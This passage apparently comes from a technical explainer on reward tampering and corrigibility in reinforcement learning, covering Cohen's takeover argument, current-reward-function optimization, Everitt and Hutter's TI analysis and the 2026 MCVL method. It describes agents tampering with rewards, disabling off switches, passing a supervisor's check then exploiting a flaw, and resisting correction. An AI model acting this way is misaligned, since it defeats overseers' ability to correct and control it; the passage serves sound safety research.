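With $p = 0.25$, this requires $w$ to be above 50% in a three-state episode, 8% in a ten-state episode and 0.7% in a hundred-state episode. An agent with a long future should therefore run the test even if it thinks the explanation is very unlikely. In this game the explanation is true, so an agent that tests it goes on to collect rocks until the episode ends.

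### The assumptions and the replies to them

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) defends one by one. In simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and probably acts rationally on them.
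3. It probably has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its reward follows the signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to tampering, and the other two make it catastrophic. An agent that controls its reward signal would still want to protect it, and as the article in The Conversation points out, more energy can always reduce the risk of damage a little further. That would put the agent in competition with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

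Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to work out what earns points. Critics reply that trained systems may not pursue reward at all, which is a separate dispute. A simple learner may also come across tampering without forming any hypothesis. An agent that chose both actions in the three-state game at random would ask the fool and then collect a rock in one episode out of 16. Everitt and Hutter note that once an agent has received some tampered rewards by accident, a good learned model of its rewards will predict more tampered rewards.

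Cohen designed an agent that would choose not to run the test. It considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. In the small game, it would judge a visit to the fool by the model in which the rock earns nothing, so it would stay with diamonds. Another approach keeps an agent's behavior close to that of the people it imitates. Cohen expects this approach to become much less useful once agents generally outperform people. Cohen also doubts that ordinary progress would produce many advanced agents that avoid rational testing.

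The assumption about bias depends most on the agent's surroundings. For a program that has seen only chessboards, "winning earns reward" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Such a program might never give the second explanation much weight. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to model computers and cameras, so the explanation based on the signal adds little complexity.

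An interviewer asked whether trainers could cover the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough complications of this kind might make the explanation too elaborate for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate that possibility.

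Designers can make the test less worthwhile by having the agent care only about its next few rewards, which is why the three-state game requires a credence of 50%. They can also hide the agent's rewards from it. Cohen's essay concedes that the original argument left out a necessary assumption, that a test is possible. Without a test, a rational agent gives weight to both explanations. In the magic-box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also trying to improve the world. In the ten-state game, hiding the rewards weakens the incentive to visit the fool without removing it, raising the required credence from 8% to 28%.

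Cohen's own counterexample to the assumption about what an agent can achieve is a sealed room. The agent and the person who rewards it stay inside for a whole episode, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent could still mislead that person, so the design limits the damage from feedback tampering but doesn't prevent it.

Cohen argues that other AI systems might not help people contain a dangerous agent. Advanced systems guarding it would also want control of their own rewards, so the stronger agent could win them over by offering them that control.

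Cohen also gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how often the assumptions would fail among very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions. He gives a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35% of these agents, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He gives a 10% chance that every one of these agents violates at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The conclusion that past data cannot separate the two explanations doesn't depend on them.

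In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen doubted that less capable agents would tamper on a smaller scale, because people would switch them off. The small game suggests that this depends on how well the agent can do honestly. Suppose the user may notice a visit to the fool and switch the agent off before it collects anything. With ten states and a 25% chance of finding a diamond, the agent still does better by visiting the fool unless the chance of shutdown is above 72%. With a hundred states and a 90% chance of finding a diamond, a 10% chance of shutdown deters it. The threat of shutdown therefore works best on agents that are good at their task, because they have much more to lose.

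## Judging future plans by the current reward function

The threat of shutdown makes tampering riskier but doesn't reduce the reward when tampering succeeds. Another remedy, called current-reward-function optimization, is to have the agent score its plans by its current reward function, so that even successful tampering gains it nothing. In the three-state game, the agent visits the fool because a rock will earn a reward of 1 after the visit. If the agent valued the rock by the answer it already has, "diamond", the rock would be worth 0 and the visit would waste a step.

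### Which reward function counts

Suppose the agent is choosing its action at step $k$ of an episode with $m$ states. A standard reinforcement learner maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

which scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force when that state arrives. A current-reward-function optimizer maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

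The two sums differ in one subscript. The value of $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent acts at step $k$, so no action at that step can raise the second sum by changing $\Theta_k$. At the next step the agent replans with $\Theta_{k+1}$, so it does adopt new reward functions, but only once they take effect.

In the tile grid, a standard learner gains 2 per step by flipping the rock tile when the goal area contains one diamond and one rock. A current-reward-function optimizer gains nothing from the flip because it still counts the rock as −1. It would do better to push the rock out of the goal area.

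The agent can compute the second sum only if it can query the reward program about hypothetical states, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow.

An agent that plans with a reward model learned from experience doesn't get the same protection, because the model learns to predict observed rewards, which come from $\Theta_t$. After the agent accidentally steps on the rock tile a few times, the model will correctly predict a reward of +1 per rock for a plan that flips the tile. The more accurate the model becomes, the closer the agent comes to maximizing the first sum. Hiding the tile from the model doesn't help much. If half of its data came from each setting, the model would predict a reward of 0 per rock, which is wrong under both.

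In online reward modeling, the reward model learns from the user's feedback instead of from the rewards, so the agent can safely query the model's current version.

The imagined states also come from a model, and a plan can score well just because that model is wrong. Everitt and Hutter consider this a milder problem than tampering, since a plan that exploits the model's errors will usually fail in the real world. They also argue that the agent has no reason to deceive itself, because it compares plans by what it believes now about future states. A plan that would leave it falsely believing it has a pile of diamonds scores no better than one that leaves it with no diamonds.

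### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The idea came from work on programs that modify their own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that defines its goal, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program judges each rewrite by its current goal. If it used the goal that the rewrite installs, it could prove almost any rewrite useful by making the new goal trivial to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter think this work may be the first appearance of both the problem of reward-function tampering and its solution.

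Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that using the current goal is only half of what the agent needs. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By submitting a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. They compare three ways for the agent to value this command:

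- The agent scores each future step with whatever utility function will then be in force. Sending the command is optimal, and the agent's only remaining concern is that nobody restores the old function.
- The agent scores the future with its current function but does not foresee that the command would change how it plays. The command then looks harmless, and the agent is indifferent to sending it.
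- The agent scores the future with its current function and does foresee the change. It leaves the command alone, because its later self would stop trying to win.

The paper proves a theorem about each agent. The most reassuring theorem shows that if the third agent's initial policy is optimal, any policy it later changes into will do equally well by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The indifferent agent also has such a policy, but it may choose a different optimal policy and damage itself.

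The theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false wins, which would be input tampering. Also, if the designers had specified the wrong utility function, the third agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they had meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### Whether the agent foresees its own change of goal

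An agent that always uses its latest reward function can undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for this when it plans, like the third chess player. A TI-ignoring agent, like the second, plans as if its later actions will serve today's reward function.

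A TI-considering agent works backward from the last decision of the episode. It first calculates which action it would take there under each reward function that might be in force by then. It then moves back one step, looks for the best action given what its later self will do, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Throughout, it scores the resulting states with the current reward function.

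In the causal influence diagram, each decision belongs to a separate agent, because each may serve a different reward function. For the agent that chooses $A_1$, the important path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3; \Theta_1).$$

The first action can affect the next reward function, which determines what the agent will try to do at the second step. The result of that second step counts toward the first agent's score. The information rule does not apply here, because $A_2$ counts as another agent's decision. The first agent does best if the second one shares its goal, so it has an incentive to preserve its reward function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general would have this incentive.

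The agent only needs to preserve the behavior that the reward function produces. It would have no incentive to prevent a change that doubled the value of a diamond to +2 and of a rock to −2, because the same actions would still be best.

A TI-ignoring agent has a simpler calculation because it doesn't need to predict future reward functions. It imagines possible courses of action from now to the end of the episode, scores them all with the current function, and takes the first step of the best one. In its diagram, the second decision is an imaginary one made using $\Theta_1$, so there is no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to that decision and the path above does not exist. The agent will still use $\Theta_2$ for its real second decision, but it plans as if it will keep using $\Theta_1$. This false assumption removes its reason to resist correction.

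The assumption originated in work on interrupting agents. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) wanted agents that would not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. An agent that ignores how an interruption will affect its later behavior has no reason to do either.

### Scoring the expert and the fool

When a reward model learns from people, a TI-considering agent can preserve its current reward function by influencing their feedback, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Honest and foolish answers can both redirect the agent's later actions, so it has the same reason to avoid either.

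The three-state game illustrates this. The table gives the total reward that each variant expects after each possible first action, if the user wants diamonds and a search finds one 25% of the time. The agent starts with the correct answer, "diamond", in the first two columns of scores and with the wrong one, "rock", in the last two.

| First action | "Diamond", TI-considering | "Diamond", TI-ignoring | "Rock", TI-considering | "Rock", TI-ignoring |
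|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Collect a rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask the expert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the fool | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent starts with "diamond", both variants look for diamonds rather than ask the fool. A longer episode doesn't change this. In the ten-state game, where visiting the fool was worth 8 to the standard agent, a TI-ignoring agent expects 2.25 from looking for diamonds throughout and 2 from asking the fool first.

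The TI-considering agent gives the fool a score of 0 when its current answer is "diamond", and gives the expert a score of 0 when its current answer is "rock". In both cases it expects its later self to spend the last step on something worthless by its current standard. It cannot tell that one of these changes would be an improvement, because it judges both by the standard that needs correcting.

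For the TI-ignoring agent, asking either adviser uses one step and has no other effect. If the visit took no steps, the agent would be indifferent to it. Suppose the user still wants diamonds, the rocks and diamonds are in a quarry, and an adviser on the direct route there speaks to anyone who passes. The direct route takes two steps and a detour takes four. In a ten-state episode, the agent takes nine actions, so it has seven attempts to collect something if it goes directly and five if it takes the detour.

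| Agent's current answer | Adviser on the direct route | Intended reward, TI-ignoring | Intended reward, TI-considering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rock" (wrong) | Expert | 1.75 (direct) | 0 (detour) |
| "Diamond" (right) | Fool | 0 (direct) | 1.25 (detour) |

In the first row, the TI-ignoring agent expects seven rocks from the direct route and five from the detour, so it goes directly. On the way it hears the expert say "diamond" and uses its seven attempts to collect diamonds. The TI-considering agent foresees this change and, by its current reward function, values the direct route at 0, so it walks around the expert and collects five unwanted rocks. If it were unsure what the expert would say, it would take the detour whenever it thought the chance of a correction was above 2 in 7, or about 29%.

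In the second row, the TI-considering agent does better. It avoids the fool for the same reason it avoided the expert, and this time its current answer is worth protecting. The TI-ignoring agent again takes the direct route, believes the fool and collects seven rocks. It has no incentive to have its feedback corrupted, but it also does nothing to prevent this.

### How the map decides the result

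The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper tests TI-ignoring agents in a grid much like the one in the first row of that table, with good results. The reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds, which is wrong. Besides the two tiles that flip these values, the grid has a tile marked "user" that sets both correctly when the agent steps on it. A TI-considering agent avoids all three tiles and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user tile or tamper with the values, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

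This depends on where the tiles are. The agent starts with a wall to its right and the user's tile directly below it. The rocks are below and to the right, so every shortest route to a square where it can push a rock toward the goal area begins with a step onto the user's tile. Going around the tile takes two extra steps. The agent is on its way to collect rocks when it receives the correction.

If the user's tile were one square further left, the agent would walk past it and gather rocks for the whole episode. If the tile for the value of a diamond were directly below the agent, the agent would step on it, making diamonds worth +1 and leaving rocks at +1. The agent would then gather both, having tampered with its reward function without an incentive to do so.

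### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and Hutter's argument that a TI-considering agent can only want to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions. The argument that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all depends on two of them.

Both arguments require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function, or if developers inspect a learned reward model and switch the agent off when its values look wrong. The diagram then has an arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $S_3$, and the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ bypasses the agent's later decisions. Even a TI-ignoring agent could then have a reason to change its reward function so that it looks acceptable to the developers.

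Both arguments also require the reward function to be state-based, meaning it scores the ordinary state of the world and not the reward parameters. A designer might break this assumption by adding a penalty for any change to the reward function. The penalty would discourage tampering, but it would also give a TI-ignoring agent a reason to block the user's corrections. The 2016 paper on self-modification also notes that some changes an agent makes to itself are useful, such as one that makes it compute faster, and that it may be hard to write a penalty that spares them.

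The remaining assumption is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. Suppose the user lowers the value of diamonds whenever the mine is nearly empty. A TI-considering agent could then learn about the mine by prompting the user to update the values. More generally, Everitt and Hutter worry that the user's reaction to a change could reveal something useful, which would give the agent a reason to make the change. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if its later actions will not depend on later reward functions.

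Privacy is harder to guarantee when the reward function comes from a person, because that person also acts in the world. Suppose the current function mistakenly rewards rocks in the goal area, and the user keeps removing them. A TI-ignoring agent could gain by persuading the user that rocks are valuable, since the user would then leave them there. The agent would do this to keep the rocks in place, not to change the feedback, but the user's next feedback would still favor rocks.

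### What a TI-ignoring agent leaves undone

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A TI-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible if the assumptions hold. It lacks the two further incentives that strong corrigibility requires, which are to keep the user able to make updates and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user may later object to.

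An agent that judges future plans by its current reward function doesn't seek correction. In the three-state game, an agent that starts with "rock" collects rocks until the episode ends and never asks the expert. With ten states, it collects nine rocks and gets no intended reward, although asking the expert once would have left eight searches, which yield two diamonds on average. The problem is worse in the grid with two advisers, because every plan scores 0 until someone has given feedback, so the agent has no reason to visit anyone. Agents that treat feedback as evidence about a hidden intended reward have a reason to ask.

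A TI-ignoring agent also doesn't maintain the channel through which corrections arrive. If AIgov were such an agent, it would gain nothing by repairing the web page where AItopia's citizens submit their preferences or by keeping intruders off it. The developers would have to do both.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem of irreversible changes with a machine that makes diamonds. An agent that currently values diamonds may start such a machine even if nobody will be able to stop it when the user changes their mind. Suppose that starting the machine takes one step and that it then makes one diamond per step. In a ten-state episode, it would make 8 diamonds. If the agent first spent a step fitting an off switch, the machine would make only 7, so the agent would leave the switch out. The agent plans as if diamonds will always be worth having, and on that assumption nobody will ever need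 the switch. A TI-considering agent would have an extra reason to build the machine without a switch, because the machine would go on making diamonds after the agent's own goal had changed.

The same applies to any helper the agent assigns to its current goal, including another AI system. If the user then corrects the agent, the agent will accept the correction, but its helpers will keep pursuing the old goal.

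*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes another way to make an agent accept updates. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Any change the action makes to the goal then comes too late to affect that reward.

### Which learning algorithms behave like which variant

Most reinforcement learners learn by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, rather than planning by scoring imagined futures. Whether they account for a future change in their behavior depends on the details of the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this in environments where the action that takes place can differ from the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. Judged by the current reward function, a later change to that function has a similar effect, because it overrides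 what the agent would otherwise have done.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate toward

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the *best* action in the next state, where $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a supervisor always prevents the best action, the estimate still assumes that the agent will take it. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

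Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two candidates for this action when a supervisor can intervene. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action that the agent's policy would choose, so it ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that actually took place, so it learns to avoid states that lead to interventions. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and keep those that receive the most reward, respond to interventions in whatever way increases reward.

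Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier seen Sarsa adapt to interventions while Q-learning ignored them. They suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm evaluates the policy it is following (on-policy) or some other policy (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Each algorithm's learned policy was the same across all 100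 training runs. The last column follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

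An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by passing the supervisor's check and then exploiting the flaw where it yields the most reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa get the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be a developer's best choice, because the supervisor catches them every time and the flaw in the reward becomes obvious.

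Two small grid tasks show a drawback of ignoring interventions. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone and drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid the whisky and disable the switch. Both a supervisor's intervention and the agent's own drunkenness can make a later action differ from the chosen one, and these algorithms don't distinguish between the two causes.

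A designer can sometimes separate the agent's chosen action from the interference that changes it. If Q-learning records the move that the drunken agent tried to make instead of the one it made, the randomness becomes part of the environment, and the algorithm learns to avoid the whisky. This works when the interference depends only on the action the agent chose in its current state. It would not work for a supervisor who examines the whole policy, as in the simulation task.

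Everitt and Hutter conclude from these results that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. These labels describe how an algorithm treats its later actions, not which reward function it uses, so Q-learning on ordinary observed rewards would still learn to visit the fool. In the three-state game, its estimate for asking the fool would settle near 1, because the best next action, collecting a rock, earns 1 after the visit. To remove the incentive, the designer would also have to replace the observed rewards with scores from the current reward function. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa cover only algorithms that store a separate estimate for each state-action pair and try every pair infinitely often. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts current-reward-function optimization to learners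 that use neural networks.

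## A 2026 test of current-reward optimization in learning agents

A reward model that learns from observed rewards also learns to predict tampered ones. Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski tried to solve this by controlling which experiences the agent learns from. They presented their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), at a conference in Montréal in August 2026, in the paper *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Like a TI-considering agent, an MCVL agent predicts how a change would affect its later behavior and judges the result by its present standard. In MCVL, the change is what the agent would learn from one new experience.

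### How the agent decides what to learn from

An experience is a single step: a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Many learning algorithms keep past experiences in a store called a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. MCVL controls what enters the buffer. When a new experience arrives, the agent does the following:

1. It makes two copies of itself. One trains on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new experience, for the same number of updates.
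2. It runs both copies in simulation from the same starting states and scores them with its present estimates of reward and value.
3. It adds the experience to the buffer if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score for a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n q,$$

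where each $r_t$ is the reward that the learned reward model predicts for that step, and $q$ is the estimated value of everything after the last simulated step. The reward model and the value estimate together form the evaluator. The agent holds the evaluator fixed during a comparison but keeps training it on the experiences it admits.

In the version of rocks and diamonds the researchers used, a switch makes each rock in the goal area give a reward of +10 per step instead of −1. The agent first trains in a grid without the switch. If it later flips the switch and pushes a rock into the goal area, it receives +10 where its reward model predicted −1. The copy of the agent that trains on this experience learns to go for rocks. The evaluator still counts a rock as −1, so it scores that copy lower than the one that kept to diamonds, and the agent discards the experience.

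The early training on data without hacking is essential because the evaluator could not distinguish the +10 from real progress if the first data already contained it. For the grids, the researchers collected this seed data in safe variants with no opportunity to hack. For the robot tasks, they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the false reward.

### Seven tasks with a false reward

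The researchers use the term "reward hacking" for any change in policy that raises the observed return and lowers the intended one, so it covers gaming as well as tampering. They tested MCVL on four grids and three simulated robots. The paper shows its main results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the last two columns below list the top of each chart's scale. These values give a rough idea of how far the false reward could inflate the observed return.

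| Task | Source of the false reward | Intended performance, top of scale | Observed return, top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it means moving a box the wrong way | 50 | 200 |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time | 50 | 50 |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | 15 | 40 |
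| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Staying in a small region for 15 steps pays +50 | −5 | 30 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays ten times the contact force | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground pays a bonus | 10,000 | 25,000 |

In rocks and diamonds, a rock that stays in the goal area for 100 steps after the agent flips the switch adds 1,000 to the observed return and subtracts 100 from the intended return.

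The researchers added MCVL to two standard algorithms. They used DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, for the grids and TD3, which handles continuous movements, for the robots. They compared the results with those of the unmodified algorithms, an "Oracle" that trained on the intended reward, and a "Frozen" agent that stopped learning after the seed data. They ran each agent with ten random seeds.

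The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. MCVL's final performance on the intended objective was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, its average was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The Frozen agent did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL had learned useful behavior beyond the seed data. In three of the grids, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the Oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suspect this was because MCVL rejected experiences that would have sharply changed the agent's behavior early in training.

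In Tomato Watering, MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. All the simulated runs in the main experiments used the environment's true dynamics. The researchers tested a learned simulator only in Box Moving, the simplest task, where MCVL still matched the Oracle.

The checks require a lot of computation. With the paper's settings, each check takes 15,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps in rocks and diamonds, and 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps on Ant. To save time, the agent runs a check only if the observed reward differs from the predicted one by at least a set threshold, and admits everything else unchecked. Even so, training time rose from 75 to 135 minutes for Reacher, from 68 to 206 for Ant and from 65 to 272 for HalfCheetah.

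### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers varied the design in Box Moving, where each part of the procedure turned out to have a purpose:

- An agent that discarded every surprising reward without a check never reached the best policy, because some surprises were useful. In a variant where the +5 cell did not interfere with moving the box the right way, MCVL admitted all the experiences and learned the best policy.
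- An agent that compared its policy before and after a single training update did not reliably avoid hacking. One update hardly changes behavior, and by the time the behavior does change, the evaluator already approves of it.
- Storing rejected experiences with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalties taught the copies to avoid the hack, so the comparison no longer showed where a new hacking experience would lead.
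- With no seed training, MCVL hacked like the ordinary learner. Some runs avoided this after 100 steps of seed training, and all of them did after 300.

The checks became less reliable when the environment looked different from the one in the seed data. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors instead of one changed only the environment's appearance, but the agent rejected hacks less consistently because the reward model's predictions had become inaccurate.

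One comparison casts doubt on how much the checks contribute. The researchers froze the reward model after the seed training, let the agent keep learning from that model's rewards, and admitted every experience. This simpler agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. In Absent Supervisor it failed badly, with nine of ten runs ending below the Oracle's worst run. On Ant its observed return was about 2.7 times MCVL's, and in one run it exploited errors in the frozen model until its intended performance collapsed. (Tomato Watering doesn't allow a fair comparison, because only MCVL had the special simulator.)

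I think this is the most informative result in the paper. In most of these tasks, the seed data already contained nearly everything the agent needed to know about the intended reward, so an agent could do well without ever revising its initial estimate of that reward. The result might have been very different if the user had had new information to give.

Another common defense keeps the agent's policy close to a known safe one, and a weight sets how strongly it does so. The researchers checked whether any weight would rank the Oracle's policy above both the Frozen policy and the hacking one. For rocks and diamonds, they found none in any of the ten seeds. For Absent Supervisor, they found one in 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they derived the policies and measured the distance between them.

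### The guarantee and what it needs

Let $J(\pi)$ be the intended return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ the evaluator's score for it. Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about either copy. Call the copy that trained on the new experience $\pi^+$ and the other one $\pi^0$. If the experience would lower the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, then

$$\hat J(\pi^+) \le J(\pi^+) + \varepsilon < J(\pi^0) - \varepsilon \le \hat J(\pi^0),$$

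so the agent rejects it. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would raise the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, the agent must reject an experience that would reduce the intended return from 10 to 7. It might admit one that would reduce it to 8.5, because the evaluator could score the two copies at 9 and 9.5.

The guarantee covers one check at a time. It doesn't apply to experiences that the agent admits without a check, and it doesn't limit how much harm a series of small losses could do as the evaluator changes.

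It also needs an accurate evaluator. If the simulator is exact, Opryshko and colleagues show that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors that the reward model and the value estimate make anywhere. With the standard grid settings, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, this is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. Rewards in the grids range from −1 to 1, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40. Suppose the reward model gives a rock +1 instead of −1, an error of 2. The formula then allows a margin $2\varepsilon$ of about 63 from this error alone, and a guarantee about differences larger than 63 says nothing when no difference can exceed 40.

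The researchers expect the real margin to be smaller because both copies face the same evaluator, starting states and simulator, which cancels out many errors. But a mistake about rocks would not cancel out if one copy collected rocks and the other collected diamonds.

### A correction that contradicts the evaluator

These experiments corrupt rewards and sensors, but none includes a person whose feedback teaches the agent, so they don't test feedback tampering directly. The 2021 grid by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna had a user who could correct a mistaken reward function. The 2026 version has no user, and its reward function starts out correct, so the switch can only make that function worse.

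The rest of this section analyzes the rule and does not report results from the paper. The analysis uses the ten-state game, where the user wants diamonds, the agent has nine actions and a search succeeds 25% of the time. It ignores discounting and assumes that training on the new experience is enough to change a copy's behavior. In the first two rows of the table, the reward model's only input is which object the agent collected. In the last row, the input also includes the latest answer.

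| What the evaluator rewards | What the new experience teaches | Score without it | Score with it | Decision | Change in intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds (right) | Ask the fool, then collect rocks | 2.25 | 0 | Reject | 2.25 to 0, avoided |
| Rocks (wrong) | Look for diamonds, after the user's correction | 9 | 0 | Reject | 0 to 2.25, missed |
| Whatever the latest answer names | Ask the fool, then collect rocks | 2.25 | 8 | Admit | 2.25 to 0, suffered |

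The first row resembles the paper's experiments, and the rule works. In the second row, the user has noticed the mistake and stopped rewarding rocks. The agent collects a rock, receives 0 where it expected 1, and runs a check. A copy that switches to collecting diamonds scores 0 by the old standard, so the agent discards the experience and restarts the episode. The same thing happens with the next rock. The agent still doesn't learn from the user's feedback, although it hasn't silenced the user as a TI-considering agent might.

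The guarantee doesn't prevent this. An evaluator that gives nine worthless rocks a score of 9 has an error of at least 9, so the guarantee covers only improvements of more than 18, and no policy in this game can earn more than 9. The paper warns more generally that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

The agent may still accept part of a correction. Suppose it finds a diamond and receives 1 for it. Because searches usually fail, a copy that trains on this experience might keep collecting rocks. Both copies would then score the same, so the agent would admit the experience and the evaluator would learn that diamonds are worth 1. The agent would still reject experience showing that rocks are worth nothing, because a copy that switched to diamonds would score 2.25 instead of 9. If every search succeeded, both copies would score 9 and the agent would accept the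 whole correction. The agent therefore accepts a correction more easily when it can do just as well by its old standard after the change.

Slow changes can also avoid the checks. The grid agents ran a check only when a reward differed from the prediction by at least 0.05. A user could therefore move the value of a rock from +1 to −1 in a little over 40 small shifts without triggering a check, provided the reward model adjusted after each one. An agent could also avoid checks by gradually changing the user's mind, because the user's ratings would never differ enough from the reward model's predictions to trigger one.

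A teacher whose views change presents a harder problem than one who made a mistake at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that judge everything by a person's initial preferences and find that this can cause "reward lock-in". In one example, a therapy chatbot's user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot may go on encouraging them even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Judged by Bob's original preferences, it should never do so, but if he already believed the theories when the system learned those preferences, it should keep showing them to him. An MCVL agent is less rigid, because its evaluator learns from whatever data the agent admits. But its checks compare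 a change in Bob's ratings with what the evaluator learned earlier and don't take into account how the change came about, so they could reject the result of honest reflection as readily as the result of manipulation.

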